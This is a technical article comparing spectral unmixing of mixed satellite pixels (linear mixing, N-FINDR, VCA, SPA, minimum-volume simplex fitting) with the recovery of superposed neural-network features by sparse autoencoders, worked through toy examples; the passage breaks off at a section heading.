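# What spectral unmixing in remote sensing teaches about separating superposed features in neural networks

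## Mixed pixels and superposed features

Spectral unmixing is a family of remote-sensing methods for estimating which materials lie inside one pixel of an image and how much of the pixel each covers. The images come from imaging spectrometers, instruments on aircraft and satellites that measure the light from each patch of ground in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. A patch usually holds more than one material, so its spectrum (its brightness in each band) is a blend of those materials' spectra.

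Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face a similar problem. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an activation. Many of them think an activation is a sum of contributions from separate features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". A network seems to represent more features than an activation has numbers, a condition they call superposition. Their main tool for recovering the features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list.

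Both fields measure a vector and try to decompose it into a weighted sum. They have developed mostly separately, and no published work appears to compare them in full. Claims about what one field could borrow from the other are therefore mostly inferences, and their reliability depends on how closely the two kinds of mixing match.

### How a pixel comes to be mixed

EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, is a good example of the hardware. According to NASA JPL's *EMIT Instrument Specs*, a two-mirror telescope focuses light from the ground onto a slit 30 micrometres wide and 37.2 millimetres long. The slit lets through a thin line of the scene, and a diffraction grating behind it, a surface with very fine grooves, sends each wavelength at a slightly different angle. The light falls on a detector of 1280 by 480 elements, with position along the line on one axis and wavelength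 on the other. As the station moves forward, successive lines build up an image. NASA's *EMIT Spectral Bands* lists 285 bands between 381 and 2493 nanometres, from violet light to the shortwave infrared, and NASA's *EMIT Imaging Spectrometer* gives a pixel size of 60 metres.

A square 60 metres on a side is about half the size of a football pitch and might contain two roofs, a road, some lawn and a few trees. All the light of one wavelength from that square falls on the same spot on the detector, which registers only the total. In *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview*, Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012) write that light from the different materials reaches the instrument almost completely separate, and the sensor's coarse resolution then blends it inside the instrument.

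EMIT's pixels are large, but other instruments also record mixed pixels. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 30-metre pixels for both the German satellite EnMAP, which has 242 bands, and the Italian PRISMA, which has 239. AVIRIS-NG, which flies on aircraft, records 425 bands with pixels of 1 to 5 metres, and even these pixels can hold both a shrub and the bare soil around it. Software corrects the raw readings for the sensor's own response and for the gas and dust in the air, then converts them into reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that the surface sends back, though some error remains.

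### The linear mixing model

Suppose the materials lie side by side like the squares of a checkerboard, and each ray of light touches only one of them on its way to the sensor. Then the spectrum of the pixel is an average of the materials' spectra, weighted by area. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues write this as

y = M a + w

Here y is the measured spectrum, with one entry for each of B bands. M is a matrix with p columns, and each column is an endmember, the spectrum of one pure material. The vector a holds the abundances, the fraction of the pixel's area that each material covers. The last term, w, is noise and model error. Because abundances are fractions of an area, none of them is negative and they add up to 1.

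The linear mixing model fails when light bounces between materials before it reaches the sensor, and it also simplifies by assigning each material a single fixed spectrum. It is still the usual starting point. *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2026) builds on it, citing its simplicity.

A toy pixel shows what the two rules are worth. Take a sensor with only two bands and three materials, with spectra (0.1, 0.6), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Let them cover 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the pixel. Without noise the sensor measures

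band 1: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.24

band 2: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.46

Unmixing goes the other way, from (0.24, 0.46) back to the abundances, with the three spectra known. Two bands give only two equations for the three unknowns, so other abundances also reproduce the measurement exactly, such as 0.55, 0.55 and 0.04, or 0.5625, 0.6125 and 0. These add up to 1.14 and 1.175, so the sum-to-one constraint rules out both. The constraint is the third equation, and only the true abundances satisfy all three. Replacing it with a rule of "use as few materials as possible" would have given the wrong answer. The first and second materials can reproduce the measurement without the third, as above, and the first and third can do so without the second (at 0.44 and 0.392), so the rule would have left out a material that is present, without determining which one.

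The sum-to-one constraint can fail because an algorithm's list of materials may not include everything in a pixel, in which case the fractions of the listed materials should add up to less than 1. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues note this but leave open whether it is better to relax the constraint or to treat the missing material as part of the modelling error.

The spectra are often unknown as well. Blind unmixing estimates M and the abundances together from all the pixels of an image, which amounts to factoring one large matrix into two smaller ones.

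The number of columns in M is partly a matter of choice, because the list of "pure" materials depends on what the analyst wants to know. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues imagine an image of bricks on the ground, with mortar between them and two kinds of plant growing through the cracks. This scene could be modeled with four endmembers, but if the mortar covers very little of the area, an analyst may prefer a single endmember for "brick" and leave mortar out. An analyst who needs to measure mortar may not care about telling the plants apart, since their spectra can be similar. If one of the plants is an invasive species that must be removed, the two plants need separate endmembers. Someone who only wants the total chlorophyll in the scene needs none of these distinctions.

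Standard test images nevertheless come with short, agreed lists of endmembers. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (2026) uses three for the Samson scene and six for a scene of Washington, DC.

### Features and superposition

The current account of superposition goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They describe the idea as older, with related ideas in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. They consider three definitions of a feature without settling on one, but write with one of them in mind, roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network.

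The account has two parts. One is that features are directions. If feature i is present with strength x_i and has the direction w_i, then the activation is

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + ...

A feature can be a very complicated function of the input; the claim is only that the last step, from feature strengths to activation, is a plain sum. This is the counterpart of the linear mixing model, but no law of optics supports it, so the evidence has to come from trained networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested it directly on an image network. They gave the network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and checked whether the first two activations added up to roughly the third. Over ten further examples, the sums matched the activations for the combined pictures better than a baseline did (p below 0.00001). Adding the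 images pixel by pixel gave no such match (p about 0.88). Ten examples are not many, and a close match is weaker evidence than an exact sum, but the hypothesis predicts this kind of additivity.

The directions can also outnumber the dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, and n dimensions have room for n. A network can fit in more if the directions aren't exactly at right angles, but then, when one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction picks up a little of it. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

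"Toy Models of Superposition" trained very small networks on invented data to see when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, even though the features then interfere with each other. Each of five features was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and the experiments varied how often it was zero. The network compressed the five values, x, into two numbers, h = W x, and then rebuilt all five as ReLU(Wᵀ h + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. When all the features were always active and some mattered more than others, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features mattered equally and each was active on 5% of inputs, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

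This arrangement works well when features are rarely active together. The pentagon's five directions are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1 and only one feature is active, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.309, and those along the two far ones are −0.809. ReLU removes the negative readings. An offset of −0.309 removes the other two but also shrinks the correct reading to 0.691, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks lengthen their vectors to compensate. If the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, no feature is active on 77% of inputs and exactly one is active on 20%. Two or more are active on only about 2.3%, and the serious errors occur on those inputs. The ReLU is essential, because storing more features than there are dimensions never helps in a purely linear version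 of the network.

How far this extends to large networks is less certain. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is often inferred from neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this evidence isn't enough. If two features lie at right angles, one per neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. Shi, Li and colleagues therefore use the term only when the directions overlap and a single decoder can still read every feature back to a stated accuracy. Anyone can check both conditions in a toy model, but the features of a trained language model are unknown to begin with. Nobody has counted them, so the claim that they outnumber the dimensions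 is still a hypothesis, though a widely shared one.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts the inverse problem. Researchers collect a very large number of activations from the network under study and train a second, simpler network to compress and rebuild them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models, give the standard form. With x now standing for the activation,

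encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder takes the activation and produces a long list f of coefficients, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a column of W_dec and adds up the results. Those columns are the atoms of the dictionary, and there are many more of them than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

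loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty on f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the number of active coefficients low, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, there would be no basis for choosing among the infinitely many ways an overcomplete dictionary can reconstruct the same activation.

Early SAEs enforced sparsity by using ReLU for σ and penalising the sum of the coefficients, the L1 penalty. Because this penalty is lower for smaller coefficients even when larger ones are correct, the estimates come out too low. Two newer kinds of SAE separate whether a unit is active from how strongly it is active. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest coefficients for each activation and set the others to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in *Gemma Scope 2*, give every unit its own threshold, set coefficients below it to zero, and penalise the number that remain.

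*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the L1 version to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The team trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations, and studied one dictionary, with 4,096 atoms, in detail. Older dictionary-learning algorithms solve a new optimisation problem for each sample, much as unmixing software does when it estimates a pixel's abundances. The team chose the one-pass encoder partly because it can handle huge datasets. They also worried that a stronger solver might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

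The units of an SAE are called latents, to distinguish them from the features they may or may not match. An SAE always produces latents, even if the network has no features of the kind SAEs are designed to find.

### Two explanations for one activation

The pentagon also shows how this can go wrong even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Their directions lie 72 degrees to either side of direction 2, so their sideways parts cancel and their sum points along direction 2 with length 2 cos 72° ≈ 0.618. Feature 2 alone at that strength produces the same activation.

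An SAE that has learned all five directions exactly can reconstruct this activation with zero error using either two latents at 1, which is the true explanation, or one latent at 0.618, which is false. The loss is lower for the false explanation whether the penalty is L1 (0.618 versus 2 for the true explanation) or the number of active latents (1 versus 2).

Preferring the sparser explanation is still right on average. If features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, feature 2 occurs alone 19 times as often as features 1 and 3 occur together without it. In this instance, though, the sparser explanation is wrong, and nothing in the activation reveals the mistake. Shi and colleagues work through a more extreme case, with three directions 120 degrees apart. If all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one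 in which no feature is active.

The sum-to-one constraint that helped with the toy pixel is not enough to identify the active features here. If features 1 and 3 have weights of 0.5 each, the weights add up to 1 and the activation is 0.309 times direction 2. The constraint rules out feature 2 alone, which would need a coefficient of 0.309, but it allows other false explanations. Coefficients of 0.618 on feature 2 and 0.191 on each of features 4 and 5 add up to 1 and give the same activation. So do 0.447 on feature 2 and 0.138 on each of the other four, along with a continuous range of other solutions, since three equations cannot fix five unknowns. The L1 penalty doesn't distinguish them, because it equals 1 for all of them. Choosing the solution with the fewest active features would recover the true pair here, but this relies on the sum-to-one constraint, which holds for pixels because areas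 add up. There is no general reason for a network's feature weights to satisfy it.

### The two problems side by side

| | Spectral unmixing | Features in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Components against dimensions | Far fewer endmembers than bands: often 3 to 6, against 240 to 425 | Probably far more features than dimensions; SAE dictionaries run from about 16,000 to 1 million latents in *Gemma Scope 2* |
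| Signs | Spectra and abundances are both nonnegative | Directions have positive and negative entries; SAE coefficients are nonnegative |
| Constraints on the coefficients | Abundances add up to 1 | No fixed total; a sparsity rule instead |
| Number active per sample | A few materials per pixel | About 10 to 150 latents per activation in *Gemma Scope 2* |
| Noise | Sensor, atmosphere and modelling error | No sensor; the remainder is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild |
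| Physical model | Light adds up in the detector in proportion to area | None; the sum is a hypothesis about trained networks |
| Who decides what counts as a component | The analyst, according to purpose | In principle the network; in practice also the analyst who sets the dictionary's size and sparsity |

Both of the collisions above depend on feature directions being able to cancel each other. Materials in a pixel cannot cancel, because reflectance is never negative and adding a material to the sum can only add light.

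Noise also differs between the two fields. A computer can repeat an activation almost exactly, so the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct comes mostly from failures of the SAE or its assumptions. Shi and colleagues report a study in which a linear function of the activation predicted part of this error, with a mean R² between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary. Much of the error therefore seems to be structure that the dictionary missed.

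In the bricks and mortar example, the analyst can choose a list of endmembers to suit the job. Features are supposed to be the units the network works with, which would leave the analyst no such freedom. Yet someone has to choose the number of atoms and how strongly to enforce sparsity before training, and the latents change with those choices. For this reason, Shi and colleagues warn against treating a dictionary's size as a count of features. If a wide dictionary has separate latents for two variants of one concept, it is hard to tell whether the network makes that distinction or only the SAE does.

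The decisive difference is in the first row of the table. Suppose there are six endmembers and the sensor has 285 bands, as EMIT does. Once the six spectra are known, each pixel supplies 285 equations for six unknowns. If the spectra are reasonably distinct, ordinary least squares finds the abundances without the assumption that only a few materials are present, and the extra equations help average out the noise. (Unmixing with a library of laboratory spectra is an exception, since a library can hold more spectra than the sensor has bands.) For the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail, each activation supplies 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns. The coefficients can therefore change in at least 3,584 independent ways without changing the activation, and nonnegativity and sparsity have to resolve that ambiguity.

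Compressed sensing guarantees that if only k of d features are active and the feature directions meet certain conditions, on the order of k log(d/k) dimensions are enough to recover the coefficients exactly. However, these guarantees require known directions and a sparse solver rather than a one-pass encoder. Shi and colleagues point out that anyone applying them to a trained network has to check the conditions first.

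The same row also determines how much of the geometry of unmixing applies. Endmembers form the corners of a simplex if they are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Every point inside a simplex has exactly one set of weights that add up to 1. A simplex with p corners needs at least p − 1 dimensions, so two bands are just enough for the three spectra of the toy pixel, which form a triangle. Five feature directions in a plane cannot form a simplex, because that would take at least four dimensions. Their convex hull is a pentagon, and a point inside it has many sets of weights that add up to 1.

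## Finding pure pixels with N-FINDR and vertex component analysis

When the endmember spectra are unknown, the shape of the data can reveal them. Each pixel is a point in a space with one axis per band. Because a mixed pixel's spectrum is a weighted average of pure spectra, mixtures of two materials lie on the straight line between the two pure spectra, mixtures of three fill a triangle, and mixtures of four fill a tetrahedron. The corners of these shapes, called simplexes, are the only points that aren't averages of other points in the shape, so a pixel at a corner has the spectrum of one pure material.

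The pure-pixel assumption is that the image contains at least one pure pixel for every endmember. *On Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Ma, 2021) points out that, under this assumption, finding the endmembers only requires finding the right p pixels, where p is the number of endmembers, which the analyst usually supplies.

Most of these algorithms first reduce the number of dimensions in the data. Without noise, the spectra of p endmembers and their mixtures lie in a subspace of at most p dimensions, while the sensor records hundreds. Projecting the data onto that subspace removes most of the noise and almost none of the signal. In a simulation with five endmembers, Bioucas-Dias and colleagues used this projection to raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 30 to 46.6 decibels, a 46-fold increase.

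The two-band toy sensor is enough to show how the algorithms work. Its three materials are A (0.1, 0.6), B (0.3, 0.2) and C (0.5, 0.5). An example image has five pixels: one pure pixel of each material, the earlier mixture P at (0.24, 0.46), and Q, half B and half C, at (0.4, 0.35).

### The pixel purity index

The pixel purity index (PPI) draws a random line, projects every pixel onto it and records which two pixels land at the ends. A mixed pixel's position on the line is a weighted average of the endmembers' positions, so it can't fall outside their range. After many random lines, the pixels recorded most often are the most likely to be pure.

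In the toy image, the triangle has angles of about 49 degrees at A, 60 at B and 70 at C. When the pixels are projected onto a random line, a corner with angle θ lands at one end with probability (180 − θ)/180. A thousand lines should therefore give about 726 counts for A, 665 for B and 609 for C, and none for P or Q. Corners with wider angles get fewer counts, and a very wide one needs many lines before it stands out.

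A person does the last step of PPI. *A Quantitative and Comparative Analysis of Endmember Extraction Algorithms From Hyperspectral Data* (Plaza, Martínez and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which the analyst sets a cutoff for the counts, rotates the surviving pixels on a screen and picks out the extreme ones by eye. The paper's PPI results settled after 1,000 lines on simulated images, but took more than 3,000 on real ones.

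### N-FINDR

N-FINDR, which Winter (1999) introduced in *N-FINDR*, looks for the p pixels that span the largest simplex. After the data have been reduced to p − 1 dimensions, the volume is

volume = |det E| / (p − 1)!

where E is a square matrix with a row of ones on top and the p candidate spectra as columns below. The algorithm starts with p random pixels. It tries every pixel of the image in place of each current corner, keeps any swap that increases the volume, and stops when no swap does.

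Suppose N-FINDR starts with pixels A, C and Q, which form a triangle with an area of 0.035. Swapping Q for B doubles the area to 0.07. No further swap increases the area, so the algorithm returns A, B and C, which are the correct three pixels.

Testing every set of five pixels would guarantee finding the largest simplex, but an image of 10,000 pixels has about 8 × 10¹⁷ such sets. In *Minimum volume simplicial enclosure for spectral unmixing*, Hendrix, García and colleagues (2010) therefore class N-FINDR as a heuristic that can miss the largest simplex.

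### Vertex component analysis by hand

Much of PPI's computation goes to finding the same corners again. *Vertex component analysis* (Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias, 2005) introduced a method, VCA, that avoids this by choosing each new direction at right angles to all the endmembers it has already found. Those endmembers then score zero and add nothing to the score of any mixed pixel. The pixel with the largest absolute score becomes the next endmember.

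Two bands allow only two such steps, because no direction in a plane is at right angles to two different spectra at once. One remedy is to add a constant third coordinate to every pixel. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, describe this for a close relative of VCA and note that it leaves the abundances unchanged as long as they add up to 1. With a third coordinate of 1, and with directions chosen here for round numbers, the scores are:

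| Pixel | Coordinates | Step 1: (1, −1, 0) | Step 2: (4, 1, −1) | Step 3: (2, 8, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.6, 1) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.3, 0.2, 1) | 0.10 | 0.40 | −2.80 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| P | (0.24, 0.46, 1) | −0.22 | 0.42 | −0.84 |
| Q | (0.4, 0.35, 1) | 0.05 | 0.95 | −1.40 |

Step 1 selects A. Step 2 uses a direction at right angles to A and selects C. Step 3 uses the only direction at right angles to both A and C, apart from its length and sign, and selects B. The scores in step 3 also give the abundance of B in each mixture: −0.84 / −2.80 = 0.3 for P and −1.40 / −2.80 = 0.5 for Q. A fourth step is impossible because no direction in three dimensions is at right angles to A, B and C.

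VCA needs one projection per endmember, whereas PPI needs thousands. Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias report that VCA takes one to two orders of magnitude less computation than the best method then available. Barbarino and Gillis study a related method, the successive projection algorithm (SPA), which differs from VCA only in how it selects a pixel. SPA selects the pixel with the longest remaining vector, so the selection is not random.

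### Missing corners, false corners and flat triangles

If we remove B from the toy image, step 3 selects Q, and VCA returns a half-and-half mixture as a pure material. Writing P in terms of the three selected spectra then requires fractions of 0.5 for A, 0.6 for Q and −0.1 for C. The negative fraction is a clue to the error, and Plaza and colleagues treat such fractions as a sign of badly chosen endmembers. If P were missing too, the wrong endmembers would fit every remaining pixel perfectly.

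*Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023) warns that real images often lack pure pixels of some endmembers, and *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* describes the pure-pixel assumption as "rarely fulfilled in practice". Bioucas-Dias and colleagues tested N-FINDR and VCA on simulated images of 5,000 pixels with five endmembers and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. Both did very well when pure pixels were present, worse without them, and much worse when no material covered more than 80% of any pixel. Methods that fit the smallest simplex around the data still gave good results in the 80% case, but they also failed when every pixel was heavily mixed.

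An outlier causes the opposite error. If the image contains B again, along with a faulty pixel at (0.3, 0.05), the faulty pixel scores −4.0 in step 3, larger in magnitude than B's −2.8. It also enlarges N-FINDR's triangle from 0.07 to 0.10, so both algorithms select it over the real material. Ordinary noise has a similar effect in a large image, because some pixels will always fall outside the true simplex. Hendrix and colleagues note that, at a fixed noise level, adding evenly spread pixels eventually makes the largest simplex too big.

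In *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo (2021) select a group of pixels near each corner and take their mean or median. In their simulations, this beat plain VCA and SPA when the group size was well chosen, and the median tolerated a poor choice better than the mean. In *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection*, Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues (2024) instead denoise the points before running SPA.

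Similar spectra are harder to separate. Suppose B were at (0.3, 0.5), only 0.05 below the midpoint between A and C. A half-and-half mixture of A and C measured 0.05 too low in the second band would then look exactly like pure B. The same error would hardly matter for the original B, which is 0.35 below that midpoint. A triangle this flat makes the problem badly conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. Reducing the dimensions removes noise but doesn't make the triangle less flat.

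A theorem bounds SPA's error under noise. Let K be the length of the longest endmember divided by the smallest singular value of the endmember matrix. That singular value shrinks towards zero as the simplex flattens, which makes K grow. If the noise in every pixel is small enough, the error in the recovered endmembers is at most a constant times the noise times K². Barbarino and Gillis proved that with three or more endmembers this bound can't be improved in general. VCA has no such guarantee. As Nadisic and colleagues explain, VCA has some chance of selecting any point that noise pushes outside the simplex.

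### Published accuracy against noise

Barbarino and Gillis tested how conditioning affects SPA, using 10 corners in 40 dimensions. With well-conditioned corners, SPA found every corner in all 30 test matrices at noise levels up to 0.136 times the signal's size. When the largest and smallest singular values of the corner matrix differed by a factor of a million, that limit fell to 0.000005. Improved variants of SPA raised it only to 0.00002.

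Plaza and colleagues built their test scenes from real spectra of Jasper Ridge, a nature reserve in California. In a scene with two materials and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10:1, PPI and N-FINDR returned endmembers that didn't match the true spectra. In a scene with five materials, some of PPI's endmembers still failed to match at 70:1, but all six methods in the comparison did well at 110:1. The sensor's signal-to-noise ratio was much higher, between 400:1 and 1000:1 in the year of the recording, and on the real image all six methods found matches for the five materials. That test was probably easier, however, because the team had picked the reference spectra from the same image.

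These results look worse than those of Bioucas-Dias and colleagues, whose ratio of 30 decibels corresponds to about 32:1 in amplitude, but the two teams define the ratio differently. The materials probably matter as well. The Jasper Ridge scene contained three kinds of vegetation, and Plaza and colleagues suspect that spectral similarity explains the poor results for one of them, chaparral.

Results on standard real scenes are mixed. *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* includes SiVM, which, like N-FINDR, maximises the volume of a simplex. On the Samson scene, SiVM's mean angle from the reference spectra was 0.056 radians, slightly better than the 0.061 of A2SAN, a recent neural network. On the Urban scene, it was 0.394 radians (about 23 degrees), against 0.203 for A2SAN. SiVM placed 20th in the overall ranking, which also counted errors in abundance.

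### More features than corners

We mostly have to infer from the geometry how these algorithms would perform on a network's activations, but neither can return an overcomplete dictionary, and that limit is certain. A simplex in d dimensions has at most d + 1 corners, so N-FINDR can return at most d + 1 directions, and VCA can return d, or d + 1 with the added constant. For the 512-dimensional activations that Bricken and colleagues studied, the maximum is 513 directions, while their main dictionary has 4,096 atoms.

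Barbarino and Gillis found the same limit on a small scale. With 10 corners in 9 dimensions, plain SPA recovered at most 9. A variant that shifts the data and adds a constant recovered all 10, even at a noise level of 0.302, but it can recover only one more corner than plain SPA.

The limit comes from using a simplex, since other shapes can have more corners. If the pentagon's five features had weights that added up to 1, and each sometimes fired alone, PPI would find all five, because each would fall at an end of 40% of random lines. *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (2013) introduced a variant of SPA that can also return every corner of such a shape.

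Feature strengths also have no fixed total, which changes the geometry more than the limit on corners does. Mixing moves a pixel inward because its abundances add up to 1, but without that constraint, mixing can move an activation outward. In the pentagon, two neighbouring features at full strength give a vector of length 1.62, against 1 for either alone. The extreme points are then mixtures, and an algorithm that looks for extremes will return them as if they were features.

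Remote sensing can correct a milder version of this problem, in which uneven lighting makes a whole pixel brighter or darker, so that its weights no longer add up to 1. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe dividing each spectrum by its component along a fixed direction, which puts all the pixels back on one plane. This works only if every pixel has a positive component along that direction. Spectra have such a direction because reflectance is never negative, but the pentagon's directions surround the origin, so no such direction exists for them. Dividing each activation by its length wouldn't help either, because all the points would then lie on a sphere, where every distinct point is a corner of the convex hull.

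Even without that step, extreme points are uninformative in high dimensions. In a d-dimensional Gaussian cloud of n points with unit variance in every direction, a typical point lies about √d from the centre. Along that point's direction, the farthest of the other points reaches only about √(2 ln n). With d = 512 and the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, those distances are 22.6 and 6.8, so almost every point is extreme in some direction. Real activations are more clustered than a Gaussian cloud, but the gap between the two distances is large. PPI would also have too few counts to rank billions of points, because ten thousand random lines record only 20,000 ends.

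### How rare pure tokens are

The counterpart of a pure pixel is a pure token, one on which only one feature is active. If features fire rarely and independently, with an average of k active per token, the number active on a token approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that exactly one is active is about k e⁻ᵏ.

For k = 8, this share is 0.3%, so 8 billion tokens would include about 21 million pure ones, or about 5,000 for each of 4,096 features. For k = 20, it is 4 in 100 million, which would leave about 330 pure tokens in total, fewer than one per feature. If the 10 to 150 active latents in *Gemma Scope 2* are anywhere near the number of active features, the share would be 0.05% at k = 10 and a fraction of about 10⁻⁶³ at k = 150.

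Rare features appear alone less often than the average feature does. A feature that fires on one token in a million would appear 8,000 times among 8 billion tokens, but with k = 8 it would be the only active feature about three times.

Near-pure tokens are more common, though they may not be pure enough. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and fifteen others have strength 0.1, with all their directions roughly at right angles to each other. Together, the weak features turn the activation about 21 degrees away from the strong feature's direction. That error is nearly as large as the one SiVM made on the Urban scene.

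The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that features activate independently. Correlation between features can change the result enormously, because the share of pure tokens depends on how many tokens have very few active features, which the average doesn't show. If half of all tokens had 2 active features on average and the other half had 38, the overall mean would still be 20, but about 14% of tokens would be pure.

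Correlation can also leave a feature with no pure tokens. If a feature for French legal terms fires only when a feature for French also fires, a search for corners could at best return their sum, however much text is used. Plaza and colleagues found a similar problem with shade, which was present in most of the mixtures in their five-material scene and was hard for all six methods to recover.

### Anchor words and smaller subspaces

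Topic modelling, which describes documents as mixtures of topics, makes the same assumption using anchor words, each of which occurs in only one topic. The method describes each word by the words that appear alongside it, and this description is a weighted average over the word's topics. The weights are probabilities, so they add up to 1, and anchor words sit at the corners. According to Nadisic and colleagues, the computer scientists who introduced the first provably noise-robust algorithms of this kind didn't know about the earlier work in remote sensing.

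Here the pure items are words, and the documents can mix topics freely. A search in a network could likewise look for purity in something other than single tokens, such as averages over all the contexts of one word. The weights of the features in each average would still need a fixed total. Topic models meet this condition because their weights are probabilities, which sum to one, but a network has no such constraint.

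Restricting the search to a small subspace looks more practical. Suppose an analyst wants to separate a handful of features that rarely fire together, such as those for different languages. Most text is in one language at a time, so nearly pure examples should be plentiful. The features' strengths can vary, because SPA's guarantee only requires the weights to add up to at most 1. A five-dimensional subspace has room for five such features, or six if the weights always add up to 1.

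The other active features still interfere. If twenty of them had strength 1 and pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, they would leave a disturbance of length about 0.44 in a five-dimensional subspace, nearly half the strength of the feature being sought. In 4,096 dimensions it would be about 0.16. Averaging 25 near-pure tokens, in the manner of Nadisic and colleagues, would divide the varying part of the disturbance by five if the background features vary independently from token to token. A constant background does little harm if the analyst subtracts it first, but one that always accompanies a particular language would become part of the estimated direction for that language.

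The analyst also has to find the subspace. An analyst who already knows the features can write pure inputs, which is easier than searching for them and isn't possible in remote sensing. Klindt and colleagues did roughly this with their elephant and pink ball. Pure-pixel search would be more useful when the analyst can collect the right kind of text but doesn't know the categories within it, such as documents in unidentified languages.

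## Fitting the smallest simplex when no pixel is pure

A method that selects pixels can't return an endmember that has no pure pixel in the image, but the mixed pixels still contain information about the missing corners. With three materials, the pixels that contain only two of them lie on the sides of the true triangle, and extending two sides until they meet locates a corner.

In 1994 Craig turned this into a general rule: find the smallest simplex that contains all the pixels, and take its corners as the endmembers. As an optimisation problem, this is

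minimise the volume of the simplex with corners m_1, …, m_p

subject to every pixel being a weighted average of m_1, …, m_p

This approach shrinks a simplex around the data, which is harder than expanding one inside the data as N-FINDR does. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) note in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* that finding the smallest enclosing simplex is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time, though carefully designed approximate methods work well in practice.

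Craig's algorithm, as Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe it, moved one facet (a side of a triangle or a face of a tetrahedron) at a time. Some later algorithms reduce the data to p dimensions and work with Q, the inverse of the endmember matrix M. Multiplying a pixel by Q gives its abundances, and the pixel lies inside the simplex if these add up to 1 and none is negative. Shrinking the simplex then means increasing the determinant of Q.

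Noise pushes some pixels outside the true simplex, and a simplex that has to contain them all comes out too large. An algorithm called SISAL therefore lets pixels stay outside at a price:

maximise log |det Q| − λ × (total size of all negative abundances)

For example, the faulty pixel at (0.3, 0.05) in the toy image has abundances of −0.21 for A, 1.43 for B and −0.21 for C, measured against the true triangle. Under the strict rule, the triangle has to stretch until it contains this pixel. SISAL can leave the pixel outside for a penalty of 0.43λ.

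### Points on the facets

Bioucas-Dias and colleagues illustrate the method with three data sets. In the first, every material has a pure pixel, and the smallest simplex is the true one. The second has no pure pixels, but every facet contains at least p − 1 pixels, all lacking the same material. These pixels determine the facets and therefore the corners. In the third, every pixel is so mixed that none lies near a facet, and the smallest simplex is smaller than the true one.

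Their test on heavily mixed pixels, which every method failed, was of this last kind. They drew the abundances of the five materials from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution for fractions that add up to 1) with a parameter of 10. Each material then covers 20% of a pixel on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so almost every pixel contains all five materials. For such scenes they turn to statistical methods, which assume a probability distribution for the abundances and need more computation.

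Having p − 1 pixels on every facet isn't always enough, as the toy triangle shows. Suppose the image has six pixels, two on each side of the triangle, which mix the two materials on that side 80:20 and 20:80. The largest triangle N-FINDR could find among them has 52% of the true area, but the smallest triangle around them is the true one. If the mixtures are 60:40 and 40:60 instead, an upside-down triangle with corners at (0.14, 0.38), (0.30, 0.62) and (0.46, 0.30) also contains all six pixels. This triangle fits every pixel perfectly and has an area of 0.045, against 0.07 for the true triangle, but all three of its spectra are wrong.

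### The sufficiently scattered condition

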